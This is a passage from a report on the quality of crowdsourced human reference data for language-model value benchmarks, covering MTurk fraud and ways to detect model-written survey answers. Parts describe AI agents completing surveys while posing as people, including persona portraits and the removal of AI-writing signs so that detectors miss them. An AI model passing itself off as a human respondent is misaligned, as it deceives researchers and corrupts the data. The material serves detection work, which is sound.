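In both groups, a third of people fail the attention check and a third consider the act wrong. After the researcher drops those who failed, nobody left in group A considers the act wrong, but half of those left in group B do. The exclusion has created a 50-point difference between groups that did not differ before it.

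Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey experiment about the use of nuclear weapons, with 2,733 MTurk workers. The failure rate on the attention check was similar after two of the experiment's texts, at 6.4% and 7.5%. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed after one text and 63.7% after the other, so excluding everyone who failed would have removed quite different people from the two groups.

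Answers to a check can also depend on people's existing beliefs. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity and then said which it had described. Their answers partly reflected their existing views of the economy. Dropping people who answered wrongly would therefore tend to leave pessimists in the decline group and optimists in the prosperity group, and any difference between the groups could come from those earlier views.

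This problem also affects the results from Lundmark and colleagues, who placed all their checks after the experimental procedure. Manipulation checks appeared to work best. The effect was .08 larger among people who passed them than among those who failed, compared with .04 for simple directed-answer items and zero for hidden instructions. But because manipulation checks ask about the treatment itself, they are also the most likely to make the groups differ, so part of their apparent advantage could be bias.

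Researchers can avoid the problem by placing the check before the treatment. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* tests this approach by having people read an unrelated text and answer factual questions about it before the experiment. Those who did well later showed stronger treatment effects, and performance was largely unrelated to political views and demographics. This kind of check may therefore distort the sample less than the ones Berinsky and colleagues studied. A survey that collects moral ratings without an experimental treatment does not have this bias, but exclusions can still change whose values it counts.

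### Combining checks, reporting by attention and warning people

Using several checks can improve accuracy if the researcher sets a sensible cut-off. Take the earlier sample of 100 careless and 900 attentive people, and suppose each check again catches 60% of the careless and wrongly flags 5% of the attentive. If failures on different checks are independent within each group, the possible rules compare as follows:

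| Rule for exclusion | Careless people caught | Attentive people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a single check | 60 | 45 |
| Fails either of two | 84 | 88 |
| Fails both of two | 36 | 2 |
| Fails at least two of three | 65 | 7 |

The last rule catches slightly more careless people than a single check and wrongly removes far fewer attentive ones. Combining real checks will help less, because failures are not independent. A worker who has learned to spot one directed-answer item will spot all three, and a person who refuses one on principle will probably refuse the others. Mixing types of check should reduce both problems.

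Berinsky and colleagues also recommend several checks, but they use them to measure degrees of attention and report results at each level. Someone building a human reference could do the same, publishing the average ratings and the agreement score separately for people who failed no checks, one check, or more. Readers could then see whether excluding people changes the result, and everyone's answers would stay in the dataset. In an experiment, these checks would still have to come before the treatment.

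Warnings and training are meant to improve attention during the survey, so that fewer people need to be excluded. The evidence is mixed. Oppenheimer and colleagues had encouraging results when they made people repeat the check. Blatte and Schaffner cite a 2015 study by Clifford and Jerit in which three of four warnings at the start of a survey increased the number of people who passed later checks. That does not establish that people's other answers improved.

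Blatte and Schaffner tested a prompt in the middle of a survey. When people supported both raising and cutting police spending, they pointed this out to a random selection of them and asked whether they had meant it. Of those asked, 53% said they had meant to support both proposals. The prompt did not slow people down on later pages. A few pages later, 33% of those who had seen it contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those who had not. The respondents had already passed YouGov's screening, so a prompt might work better on a less carefully screened sample.

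## Scripted bots, server farms and people who misrepresent who they are

A respondent can pass every attention check and still be ineligible for a study because they live in another country or have already taken it under another name. Many researchers first ran into this problem in the summer of 2018, when they blamed it on bots.

### The summer of 2018

On 7 August 2018, a researcher asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else was getting worse data from MTurk. According to TurkPrime (2018), the company now called CloudResearch, the third reply suggested "maybe a machine?" Others soon reported the same problem. Many of the bad responses had "GOOD STUDY" or "NICE" as answers to open questions, and they seemed to come from the same few places: a square in Buffalo, New York, a lake in Kansas and a forest in Venezuela.

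Survey software estimates these locations from the respondent's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The estimate is rough and can put many people from one city at a single point, so a repeated location does not prove fraud. TurkPrime checked more than 100,000 past studies and found that repeated locations typically made up no more than 2.5% of a study's submissions, a share that could come from colleagues or neighbours taking part. More than 97% of studies had stayed below that level, but the rate had been rising slowly since March.

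Tim Ryan, of the University of North Carolina, thought TurkPrime was understating the problem. In July, he and Yanna Krupnikov had run an experiment about a fictional political candidate. They received 1,097 responses, 68 of them from the Buffalo location. In 47 of the 68, the respondent claimed to be 30, and all but one of those 47 claimed to be male. One respondent mentioned that the candidate had resigned, which was true only in a version of the experiment that this respondent had not seen. Ryan concluded that a single person or program was submitting several responses. He judged at least 9.38% of the data fraudulent and expected the true figure to be higher, because he found similar answers from locations that appeared only twice.

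Three accounting researchers had noticed bad data weeks before the Facebook post, and they worked out where it came from. University of Kentucky's *MTurk Research UK's Gatton College Faculty Making Waves* describes how they looked up the IP addresses behind the repeated locations. They expected household internet providers such as Verizon, but found companies with names like "Joe's Data Center". These companies run server farms, buildings full of computers that customers can rent and use from anywhere. If a worker in India browses through a rented server in Buffalo, the survey records the worker's location as Buffalo. Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2019), in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, report that such workers got past a set of conventional screens in two studies.

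### How common it was and what it did to results

Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, re-examined 38 surveys with 24,930 respondents, conducted from 2013 to 2018 and meant for people in the United States. They counted a respondent as fraudulent if the IP address was foreign or belonged to a server-rental company. The fraudulent share peaked at about 20% in the summer and autumn of 2018, but it had already exceeded 15% in April 2015. Among respondents with a visible foreign address, the largest groups were in Venezuela (about 18%) and India (about 12%).

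Older human reference data may have the same problem. If any of the moral ratings that Dillion and colleagues compared with GPT-3.5's came from MTurk, some of the raters may not have been where they said they were.

Kennedy and colleagues also examined two of the surveys closely. In the first, from August 2018, they classed 96 of 576 respondents (16.7%) as fraudulent. The survey had five quality checks, such as whether respondents gave an age that matched their year of birth and whether they could describe what the survey had asked them to do.

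| | Ordinary US address | Rented server | Foreign address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 471 | 71 | 25 |
| Failed at least one quality check | 2.8% | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Correlation between party and ideology | .86 | .45 | .44 |
| Political questions answered correctly, of 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Time spent on those questions | 30 seconds | 135 seconds | 81 seconds |

The remaining nine respondents had addresses that the database could not classify with confidence.

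The long times on the political questions suggest that many people were looking up the answers. The correlation between party and ideology is harder to fake. Americans who call themselves liberal usually support the Democrats, and someone who does not know this will often choose an odd combination. Careless answers explain only part of the drop. If the quarter of rented-server users who failed a quality check had answered at random and the others had answered like Americans, the correlation would have fallen to about .65, not .45. The comparison is rough because there were only 71 people, but it suggests that some of those who passed the checks did not pair party and ideology the way Americans usually do.

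The second survey, from September 2018, had 1,440 respondents, 26.9% of whom had suspicious addresses, including a few uncertain cases. Among people with ordinary addresses, 58.7% passed both of the survey's directed-answer items, compared with 31.1% of those on rented servers. Screening on these items therefore helped, but 17.3% of the people who passed both still had suspicious addresses.

The first survey also included an experiment in which respondents judged the character of people described in short texts. The fraudulent respondents reacted less than a third as strongly as the others to differences between the texts. Including them made the effects in the full sample about 13% smaller but didn't change the conclusions. Kennedy and colleagues warn that fraudulent responses could distort other kinds of study more, especially those that estimate how common a rare attitude or behaviour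 is.

### Programs or people?

The word "bot" remained in use even after suspect responses were traced to server farms. In 2022, Webb and Tangney published *Too Good to Be True*, about an MTurk survey in which they judged that at best 14 of 529 participants (2.6%) were humans who gave valid data.

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, replied that most of the 529 had never taken the survey. Webb and Tangney had turned away 193 as ineligible and 136 for failing a quiz on the consent form, and another 44 gave up. Sixteen of the remaining 156 (about 10%) failed an attention check, a lower rate than the 14% that Oppenheimer and colleagues found among students filling in a paper questionnaire under supervision.

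The other exclusions do not point to bots either. The survey took up to 50 minutes and, by Cuskley and Sulik's estimate, paid about $6, so people had good reason to rush. Participants also had to write at least 20 sentences about themselves. Webb and Tangney treated repetition between participants as a warning sign, but many people in their early twenties might write that they will get married or buy a car. And because the survey did not filter by location, some participants may have struggled with English.

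Cuskley and Sulik are right that none of these criteria can distinguish a program from a bored or confused person. But the data are still poor, because 14 is only 9% even of 156 people. Cuskley and Sulik cite research in which about 60% of unfiltered MTurk workers gave acceptable data, but Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues got a result much closer to Webb and Tangney's. They ran the same survey among MTurk workers in 2013, 2018, 2019 and June 2022, and the share of unusable data rose from just over 2% to almost 90%. They attributed the decline in quality to workers' varying command of English, not to bad faith.

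The most direct evidence on who was responding comes from four CloudResearch studies conducted over five years on MTurk, Lucid (a survey marketplace) and other platforms. In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) trace most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States.

In one test, people saw pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 96% of the MTurk workers with a record of poor data gave the Indian name, for example "brinjal" for an eggplant. Their other answers also looked like those of people rather than a script that fills in forms at random. They said yes more often than no, as people might if they hoped to qualify for more studies. They also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a common human bias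 called anchoring.

Moss and Litman, in *After the Bot Scare*, had used several of the same tests in September 2018. They invited workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks through server farms, and compared about 140 of them with 100 other MTurk workers. Everyone in both groups passed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs. Everyone also passed a honeypot, a hidden form that a script would fill in but a person would not see. The groups differed in other ways:

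- 89% of the server-farm group called the vegetable a brinjal, while 95% of the comparison group called it an eggplant.
- Most of the server-farm group failed a four-word English vocabulary test that 96% of the comparison group passed.
- Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency, ranged from .54 to .71 on five personality scales in the server-farm group and from .87 to .91 in the comparison group.

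The server-farm group took nearly twice as long as the others, which is consistent with reading in a second language or doing several surveys at once. They also made much better guesses about the height of Everest, which is in Nepal, just north of India, so they may live in that region.

CloudResearch then invited people whose data had looked suspect for years to video interviews, and eventually conducted hundreds. Moss describes the first in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*. He expected to meet one participant, who would be paid $25, but he saw several men in a dim room full of computers. None spoke English well enough for a conversation, so they typed. The next day he excluded that participant and invited another, and the same men appeared.

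This was a click farm, an organised group of people who complete surveys for money, often from a country other than the one they claim. Many other interviewees worked alone. In one household, several relatives shared an account and saw nothing wrong with it. MTurk interviewees often came from India, Sri Lanka or Bangladesh. On other platforms, the company also met people from Nigeria, Venezuela, Russia and China. The researchers found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale, and others in which Americans rented their accounts to people abroad and split the earnings. Some people sold courses on making money from surveys.

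In 2018, Ryan found identical answers in surveys that were in progress at the same time, and inferred that a program was helping a human. Several people sharing text in a room like the one Moss saw, or one person with several browser windows open, could have produced some of these matches.

CloudResearch sells protection against this kind of fraud, and it chose its interviewees because their data were bad. An interview also cannot rule out automation, because someone who runs a script can still attend for the $25. But Kennedy and colleagues, who sold no such product, also found little sign of bots. Six people left their first survey at the CAPTCHA, and nobody did in the second. The evidence that people produced most of the bad data in those years is therefore strong, but it does not apply to AI agents built on language models, which can name a vegetable in a picture.

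Scripted bots exist and are probably more common in surveys open to anyone with the link. Vice's *Academics Say Bots Keep Targeting Their Research on LGBTQ Health* describes a Rutgers University survey that researchers advertised on social media in May 2020. They hoped for 1,000 responses in three months and got 1,251 in two days. Some were duplicates, and others had taken about 30 seconds to answer roughly 50 questions.

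Scripted bots may still be active on MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a Prolific-funded study that looked for answers no human had written. It flagged about 16% of 400 MTurk responses and under 1% of about 4,800 from 12 other companies. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so the lead author, who works for Prolific, attributed them to old-fashioned scripts. Outside researchers cannot check this, because Prolific has not given them access to its detection tool.

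### What identity screens can and cannot see

An IP check compares the address of a person's internet connection with databases that list its country and the company that owns it. Kennedy and colleagues used one to block people at the start of a survey, after warning them to turn off any service that hid their location. Of 406 people who tried to enter, it stopped 67 on rented servers and 18 with foreign addresses. None of the 85 used the appeal process, although one complained of being an American abroad. That suggests the check made few mistakes, but an honest worker might not bother to appeal over a small payment.

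Which addresses get flagged also depends on the database. Kennedy and colleagues ran the 576 addresses from their first survey through several services. Their preferred one flagged 96 and another flagged 104, but only 67 addresses were on both lists. The second service had blocked some ordinary home connections and missed some server-rental companies. Some Americans also hide their location for privacy, and an address that looks like an ordinary home connection can still belong to someone using a borrowed account.

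Repeated map locations are a weaker signal. In the same survey, 23% of the people on rented servers had a location nobody else shared, so a search for duplicates would have missed them. They failed the quality checks about as often as the rest (25% against 24%). CloudResearch's *Understanding Geolocations and Their Connection to Data Quality* adds that repeated locations away from server farms are unlikely to indicate bad data. Deleting all responses from such locations would remove people who live or work near each other.

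Researchers can also compare account numbers, IP addresses and the wording of open answers to detect one person answering several times. But each purchased or rented account has its own number, and a careful person can vary the wording. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that between 33% and 56.4% of the accounts in two MTurk studies were probably "puppets", meaning that one person controlled several of them by hand. Such accounts can pass standard attention checks because a human is answering. They also make a sample look larger than it is and count the same person's views more than once.

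Identity documents establish only who opened an account. MTurk required American workers to supply bank and tax details, but Kennedy and colleagues note that a worker abroad could get around this through a friend or relative in the United States, or by buying an account. A platform that checks documents only at registration has the same weakness, because it would have to check again to notice that someone else was now using the account.

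Some researchers test cultural knowledge instead, with questions like the one about the eggplant. In *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, O'Brochta and Parikh gave such questions to MTurk workers in India, and 26% passed. People who belong in the sample can also fail these questions. An American who grew up in India may well say "brinjal", and a survey of American values that excludes such people no longer represents all Americans.

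Vetted worker lists, such as CloudResearch's, rely on an account's past behaviour. They can combine many weak signals that a single researcher would never see, but they help less if someone new is using the account. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes questions designed to defeat people who search for the answers. One asks whether the moon ever needs a haircut, and a Google search for it returns advice on cutting one's hair by horoscope.

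Combining screens does not remove every fraudulent respondent. Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, describes a second study with Krupnikov, this time through CloudResearch and with several attention checks. He concluded that screening out suspicious IP addresses probably helps but leaves much of the problem in place. A more basic reason to expect this, according to Dennis and colleagues, is that IP addresses were never intended to identify individuals.

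### Why nationality matters when the answers are sincere

People in other countries who read every question and answer honestly still add error to a survey of American values, though they would be good respondents for a survey of their own country. This error is hard to find because their answers are consistent and considered.

Suppose 30% of Americans approve of an act, compared with 70% of people in another country. If a fifth of an "American" sample lives in that country, 38% of the sample will approve. Recruiting more people from the same source will not correct this error. Compared with this sample, a language model that approves 30% of the time, exactly as real Americans do, will have a total variation distance of 0.08, while a model that approves 38% of the time will appear to match Americans perfectly.

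This fraud also makes countries seem more alike than they are. The true gap in this example is 40 points, but a researcher who compares the mixed sample with an accurate one from the other country will find a gap of only 32. A model that gives everyone the same answer is therefore penalized less. In most known cases of this fraud on MTurk, people abroad entered surveys meant for Americans. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to how common such surveys were and expect the same pattern wherever the incentives are similar.

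Wrong nationality often occurs alongside other problems. Moss and Litman's 2018 study included the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version this means flipping a switch, and in the other, pushing a man off a footbridge. The comparison group would flip the switch but not push the man, which is the usual result. The server-farm group chose to sacrifice the one person in both versions. More than 80% did so in the switch version, so they were not answering at random.

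Some of them may have missed the detail about pushing because their English was limited. The answer scale also ran from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", so people in the habit of saying yes would appear to approve of both acts. These explanations are simpler than a real moral difference, though that is also possible. Someone who downloaded only the ratings would conclude that a large group of Americans were willing to push a man to his death, and would score models against their answers.

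## Detecting model-written answers

Researchers can look for signs of a language model in an answer's wording, in how the text entered the form, and in a person's pattern of choices over many questions. They first have to decide which kind of model use they want to detect. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes partial use, such as translating or polishing an answer, from full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the study with little or no human oversight.

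For value data, it matters most who made the judgment. A worker who has a chatbot translate their reasons for condemning an act has still supplied the judgment. Another worker might ask the chatbot whether the act is wrong and type its verdict in their own words. Only the second worker adds to the contamination rate, the share of answers that come from a model rather than the person's own judgment. But most detectors respond to wording, so they are more likely to flag the first worker.

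### Evidence in the text

General-purpose detectors have become very accurate on long documents. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, with language models that were given only a document and instructions. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of entirely model-written texts. Among 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Carbon flagged one.

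Desai and colleagues also had the models judge separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, six leading models attributed the ideas to a person at least 95% of the time. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, which is closer to a worker retyping a chatbot's verdict, the same six models correctly identified the source of the ideas between 30% and 98% of the time. A whole story also gives a detector a plot to analyse, which two sentences about a moral dilemma do not.

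The error rate also depends on how researchers use a detector's labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower-confidence verdicts.

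Survey answers are much shorter than essays. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked four OpenAI models whether AI had written each answer from seven surveys, whose average answer lengths ranged from 14 to 33 words. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, so practically every answer flagged in them was a false alarm. GPT-3.5 flagged 6% of those answers on average, and GPT-4 flagged 42%. Today's models are far better detectors on long documents, but that doesn't show how well they would do on a 14-word answer.

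**Classifiers trained on the task.** A researcher can also train a classifier to detect model-written answers to one particular question. The training data must include answers known to have been written by people and answers from several models to the same question. Xu and Malkin cite work by Claassen and colleagues in which this approach showed promise, but it needed long narrative answers and separate training for every question.

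Good training data are also hard to get. Xu and Malkin had 88 student volunteers answer a survey in person and randomly assigned some of them to use a language model. The students did not behave like online workers. For example, they didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some submitted chatbot answers several paragraphs long, which were easy to spot.

**Human readers.** Many researchers rely on their own impressions to detect model-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers said they had seen such answers in their crowdsourced data. When asked how they recognized them, 64% named an AI-like writing style and 43% named overly fluent or generic text.

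de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, describe a sense of déjà vu while reading answers from two Prolific surveys. A South African and an American, for example, had written about different programming problems in the same order and the same reflective tone. The researchers judged 49 answers to be model-written and ran them through a commercial detector. It rated 38 of them 100% AI-generated and seven 0%, with the other four in between. Nobody knows who wrote the seven, so they could be misses by the detector or false alarms by the readers.

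**Similarity between respondents.** People who ask a chatbot the same question get similar answers. Xu and Malkin measured this similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.54 among answers they suspected were model-written and 0.35 among the others. The suspected answers also covered more themes, with a median of four compared with one for the others.

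To detect model-written answers, Zhang, Katoh and Pei had models write 20 answers to each question, then measured how similar each response was to the closest of the 20. With a similarity cut-off of 0.8, the test flagged 1.6% of answers from the 2021 surveys and 5.5% of those collected after ChatGPT's release. It produces few false alarms, but it probably misses answers from people who gave the chatbot an unusual prompt. Similarity is also weaker evidence on questions with an obvious answer, because people asked why it is wrong to kick a dog will give similar answers without using a chatbot.

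### Why short answers are hard

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model-written answer than to a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector scores two model-written answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two human answers 0.6 and 0.2. The model-written answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

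A detector has little to go on in a short answer because each word is only weak evidence. Suppose model-written and human text differ by a tenth of a standard deviation per word on whatever the detector measures, and that each word adds independent evidence. After n words, the two groups differ by 0.1 × √n standard deviations. If the scores follow normal distributions, this gives the following results:

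| Length of answer | Difference in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 words | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 31 words | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 100 words | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 751 words | 2.74 | 0.97 |

The tenth of a standard deviation is invented, but some of the lengths are realistic. The documents Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer to one open question was 31 words among suspected model users and 12 among everyone else. A detector that is excellent on essays could therefore be nearly useless on survey answers.

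Some answers, such as "my grandmother" or a rating of −3, are too short for anyone to tell from the text whether a person or a chatbot gave them.

### The ASURRE benchmark

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, built a benchmark called ASURRE to test detectors on real survey questions. They used three surveys from before 2020, so people had certainly written the original answers. One asked doctoral students about their experiences, one asked researchers about social media, and one asked technology workers about mental health. Wang and colleagues then produced model-written versions in three ways:

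- In revision, a model polished a person's answer without changing its opinions or details.
- In full generation, a model saw only the question and wrote a plausible answer.
- In agentic completion, a model first wrote a portrait of a real respondent, covering things like writing style, mood, level of English and usual answer length. A second model then used the portrait to fill in the whole survey, remembering its earlier answers and skipping questions as it saw fit. A final step removed typical signs of AI writing.

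They ran six existing detectors on the results. The table gives the AUROC of whichever did best, which overstates the performance a researcher could expect without knowing in advance which to choose. The agentic figures are averages over four versions of the instructions, some of which told the agent to skip more questions or write less.

| Survey | Full generation | Revision | Agentic, best existing detector | Agentic, new method |
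|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Social media | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Mental health | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

Failing to detect answers revised by a model does little harm to data on people's values, because the opinions are still the person's own. Agentic completion is the serious problem, and the six detectors tested did only slightly better than chance at catching it. They did not include Pangram or any of the leading models that did well on long documents, so the best detectors available now may do better.

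The new method analyzes each respondent's answers together. Wang and colleagues noticed that the agents were more regular than people. The agents answered more optional questions, typically ten in the mental health survey, compared with two for people. Their answers also varied less in length, were almost never just a word or two, and kept slightly closer to the question.

The method scores a respondent by comparing each of these four habits with the same habit in five people known to be genuine. Suppose the five answered a median of four questions, and their typical distance from that median was two. A new respondent who answered ten is six above the median, or three times the typical distance. The method repeats this for the other three habits and keeps the largest of the four results, so an agent that disguises one habit can still stand out on another. An unusually thorough person could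 also get a high score.

On average, the method raised the AUROC in agentic completion from 0.61 to 0.75, and it beat the best existing detector in 11 of 12 settings. It still misses most agents at any cut-off that rarely flags honest people. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 28% of the agents' submissions, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors.

The method also needs several open questions per respondent. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the questions, the AUROC fell to 0.66. A typical moral survey has dozens of ratings and perhaps one comment box, so the method has almost nothing to measure.

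### Copying, pasting and typing

Survey software can also record how someone enters an answer. Typing 60 words produces hundreds of keystrokes, while pasting them from a chatbot produces hardly any.

Xu and Malkin tested this kind of evidence in July and August 2025 with a survey on drones and privacy. They recruited 250 people in the United States, 150 through Prolific and 100 through MTurk, all with approval rates above 98%. The consent form told participants that the page would record their typing, clicks and mouse movements. After going through every response by hand, the researchers settled on three rules. They suspected a person of using a language model if the person did any of the following:

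- copied text from the survey at least once and also pasted in outside text, counting only passages of at least ten words
- pasted at least once for every open question, which catches people who give the chatbot a screenshot and have no need to copy the question
- said at the end of the survey that they had used AI, after reading that the answer would not affect their pay.

A single copy or paste is weak evidence that a participant used a language model, since 31% of participants did one or the other. Some pastes were stronger evidence. One participant's pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button that appears when a user selects part of a ChatGPT reply. The participant deleted those words before submitting.

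In the standard five-minute survey, the rules flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, but 39% on MTurk did, and the pasting rules had already flagged nearly all of them. Some of them may have been clicking at random, but a researcher would want to discard those answers too.

Other behaviour was less useful. People who used a model had to leave the survey page to consult it, but so did people checking their email, and counting these switches produced many false positives and false negatives. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same in both groups. Flagged people took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a minimum completion time would not catch them.

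Flagged people answered two open questions differently from the others. When asked to name the shape of a red ball, 80% of flagged people wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged people chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153.

Xu and Malkin also rated the answers from the text alone, without using the rules. Of the people they suspected, 80% had been flagged by the rules. They accepted 11 flagged people as genuine and suspected six whom the rules had passed.

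Xu and Malkin expected the flagged group to do well on a multiple-choice comprehension check, because every chatbot they tried answered it correctly. Only 67.4% of flagged people passed, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that flagged people used a chatbot for the open questions and answered the multiple-choice ones themselves without much care. If so, when someone pastes in a chatbot's comment, their ratings may also be unreliable, even though they chose those ratings themselves.

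The platform is another possible explanation. The percentages work out to 41 of the 46 flagged people coming from MTurk, compared with 8 of the 153 others. Comparing flagged with unflagged people is therefore almost the same as comparing MTurk with Prolific, and Douglas and colleagues had already found MTurk workers much less attentive. On the opinion questions, flagged people were more comfortable with a drone filming them in their bedroom, which could reflect a model's opinions, careless clicking or the kind of person working on MTurk in 2025.

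Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. Their rules would miss a person who read an answer off a phone and typed it in. They doubt that many people would bother, since retyping saves no time, though it does save thinking. The rules also stop working if the survey blocks pasting. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting in a survey of 51 MTurk workers, 14% of the responses arrived without any keystroke data, which suggests that some workers had disabled the recording. Another 29% were useless, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policy.

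A larger sample suggests a similar rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher et al., 2026) analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answer required. The researchers then checked whether each flagged person's keystrokes could have produced the submitted answer. About 9% of participants had submitted something they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this.

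These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. This fits Xu and Malkin's idea that people outsource the writing and rush through everything else. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. Keystrokes cannot show where the text came from, and Asher and colleagues allow that participants may have outsourced it in other ways, such as by getting help from another person.

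To find out how often such a test wrongly flags honest people, researchers need participants they can watch. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave their survey to 211 people in person. Their typing test checks for too few keystrokes, suspicious pasting, and unusually fast or regular typing, but allows for autocomplete. It flagged none of the 211, compared with 1.5% of a Prolific sample and 37% of a sample recruited from MTurk through CloudResearch. They designed the test to detect AI agents and warn that it may miss people who use a model only to improve their own answers.

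Retraction Watch reports that, in a study Prolific funded, the platform's own authenticity check caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With no errors among 124 people, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. For the 211 people tested in person, the corresponding limit is 1.4%.

### When the answer is only a choice

Most human references consist of ratings or labels, so there is no text to analyse and nothing for workers to paste. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this case. It is based on peer prediction, which scores people's answers against each other when nobody knows the correct ones.

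A plain count of agreement would not work, because two workers who copy the same chatbot agree all the time. The method therefore measures how much a worker agrees with other people beyond what a model's answers can explain:

1. The researcher has a language model answer all the items and groups the items by its answer. One group might contain every act that the model called wrong.
2. Within a group, the method takes one of the worker's answers and checks whether a randomly chosen peer agreed on the same item. Agreement earns a point.
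3. It then compares the worker's answer with the peer's answer to a different item in the group. Agreement here costs a point.
4. The worker's score is the average result, with each group weighted by its share of all the items.

Suppose honest workers call 70% of the acts in this group wrong. Any two of them both call 60% of the acts wrong and both call 20% fine, so they agree on 80%. If each judged a different act, their answers would match only by chance, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A worker who copies the model calls every act in the group wrong.

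| Pair of workers | Agree on the same act | Agree on different acts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| One copier and one honest worker | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A copier scores zero because they give the same answer for every act in the group, so their answer agrees with a peer's answer to one act no more than with the peer's answer to another. A worker who answers at random also scores zero on average. In practice, a copier may score slightly above zero because their chatbot will not always give the same answer as the researcher's model. When there are more than two options, the method counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than expected by chance.

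The method assumes that, within these groups, pairs of honest answers are more strongly related than pairs that include a copied answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this assumption on two sets of human labels with five language models. The assumption held when the researcher and the worker used the same model, but was less reliable when they used different ones. A researcher who doesn't know which chatbot workers favour can calculate the score with several models and keep the lowest.

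The guarantee covers workers who answer some items honestly and copy or guess the rest, but not those who form an opinion on each item and then combine it with the chatbot's. Ruling out such combined answers would require the researcher's model to account for all the similarity between copied answers, which it did not do in the tests.

To measure the method's accuracy, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some real workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common label. With workers who had labelled social media comments, the average AUROC was 0.85 for hateful, 0.94 for offensive and 0.91 for toxic. Without the grouping by a model's answers, the scores were 0.84, 0.92 and 0.89, so the grouping added little. It helped much more with workers who had compared pairs of chatbot answers, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.85. Some of the original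 workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had also been cheating or had received harder items.

These workers had each labelled an average of 73 comments or about 180 pairs, so a moral survey with 30 scenarios would give noisier scores. The simulated cheaters also copied models that are now old. If newer models predict human judgments better, they leave less of the agreement between humans unexplained, and the gap between honest workers' scores and copiers' scores will shrink.

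In a value benchmark, an honest person who agrees with the model on every item gives the same answers as a copier, and also scores zero. Removing low scorers would therefore remove some people because they agree with the model, which would lower the agreement score. It could also remove people with unusual moral views, because few peers share their opinions. The scores are better suited to checking whether a dataset contains many copiers than to deciding whose answers to delete.

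### From the flagged share to the true share

Like the failure rate on an attention check, the share of answers that a detector flags can be far from the true share. If the researcher knows the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, a simple formula corrects for this. The flagged share is made up of correct and false flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

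Sensitivity here is the share of model-written answers that the detector flags. Solving for the true share gives:

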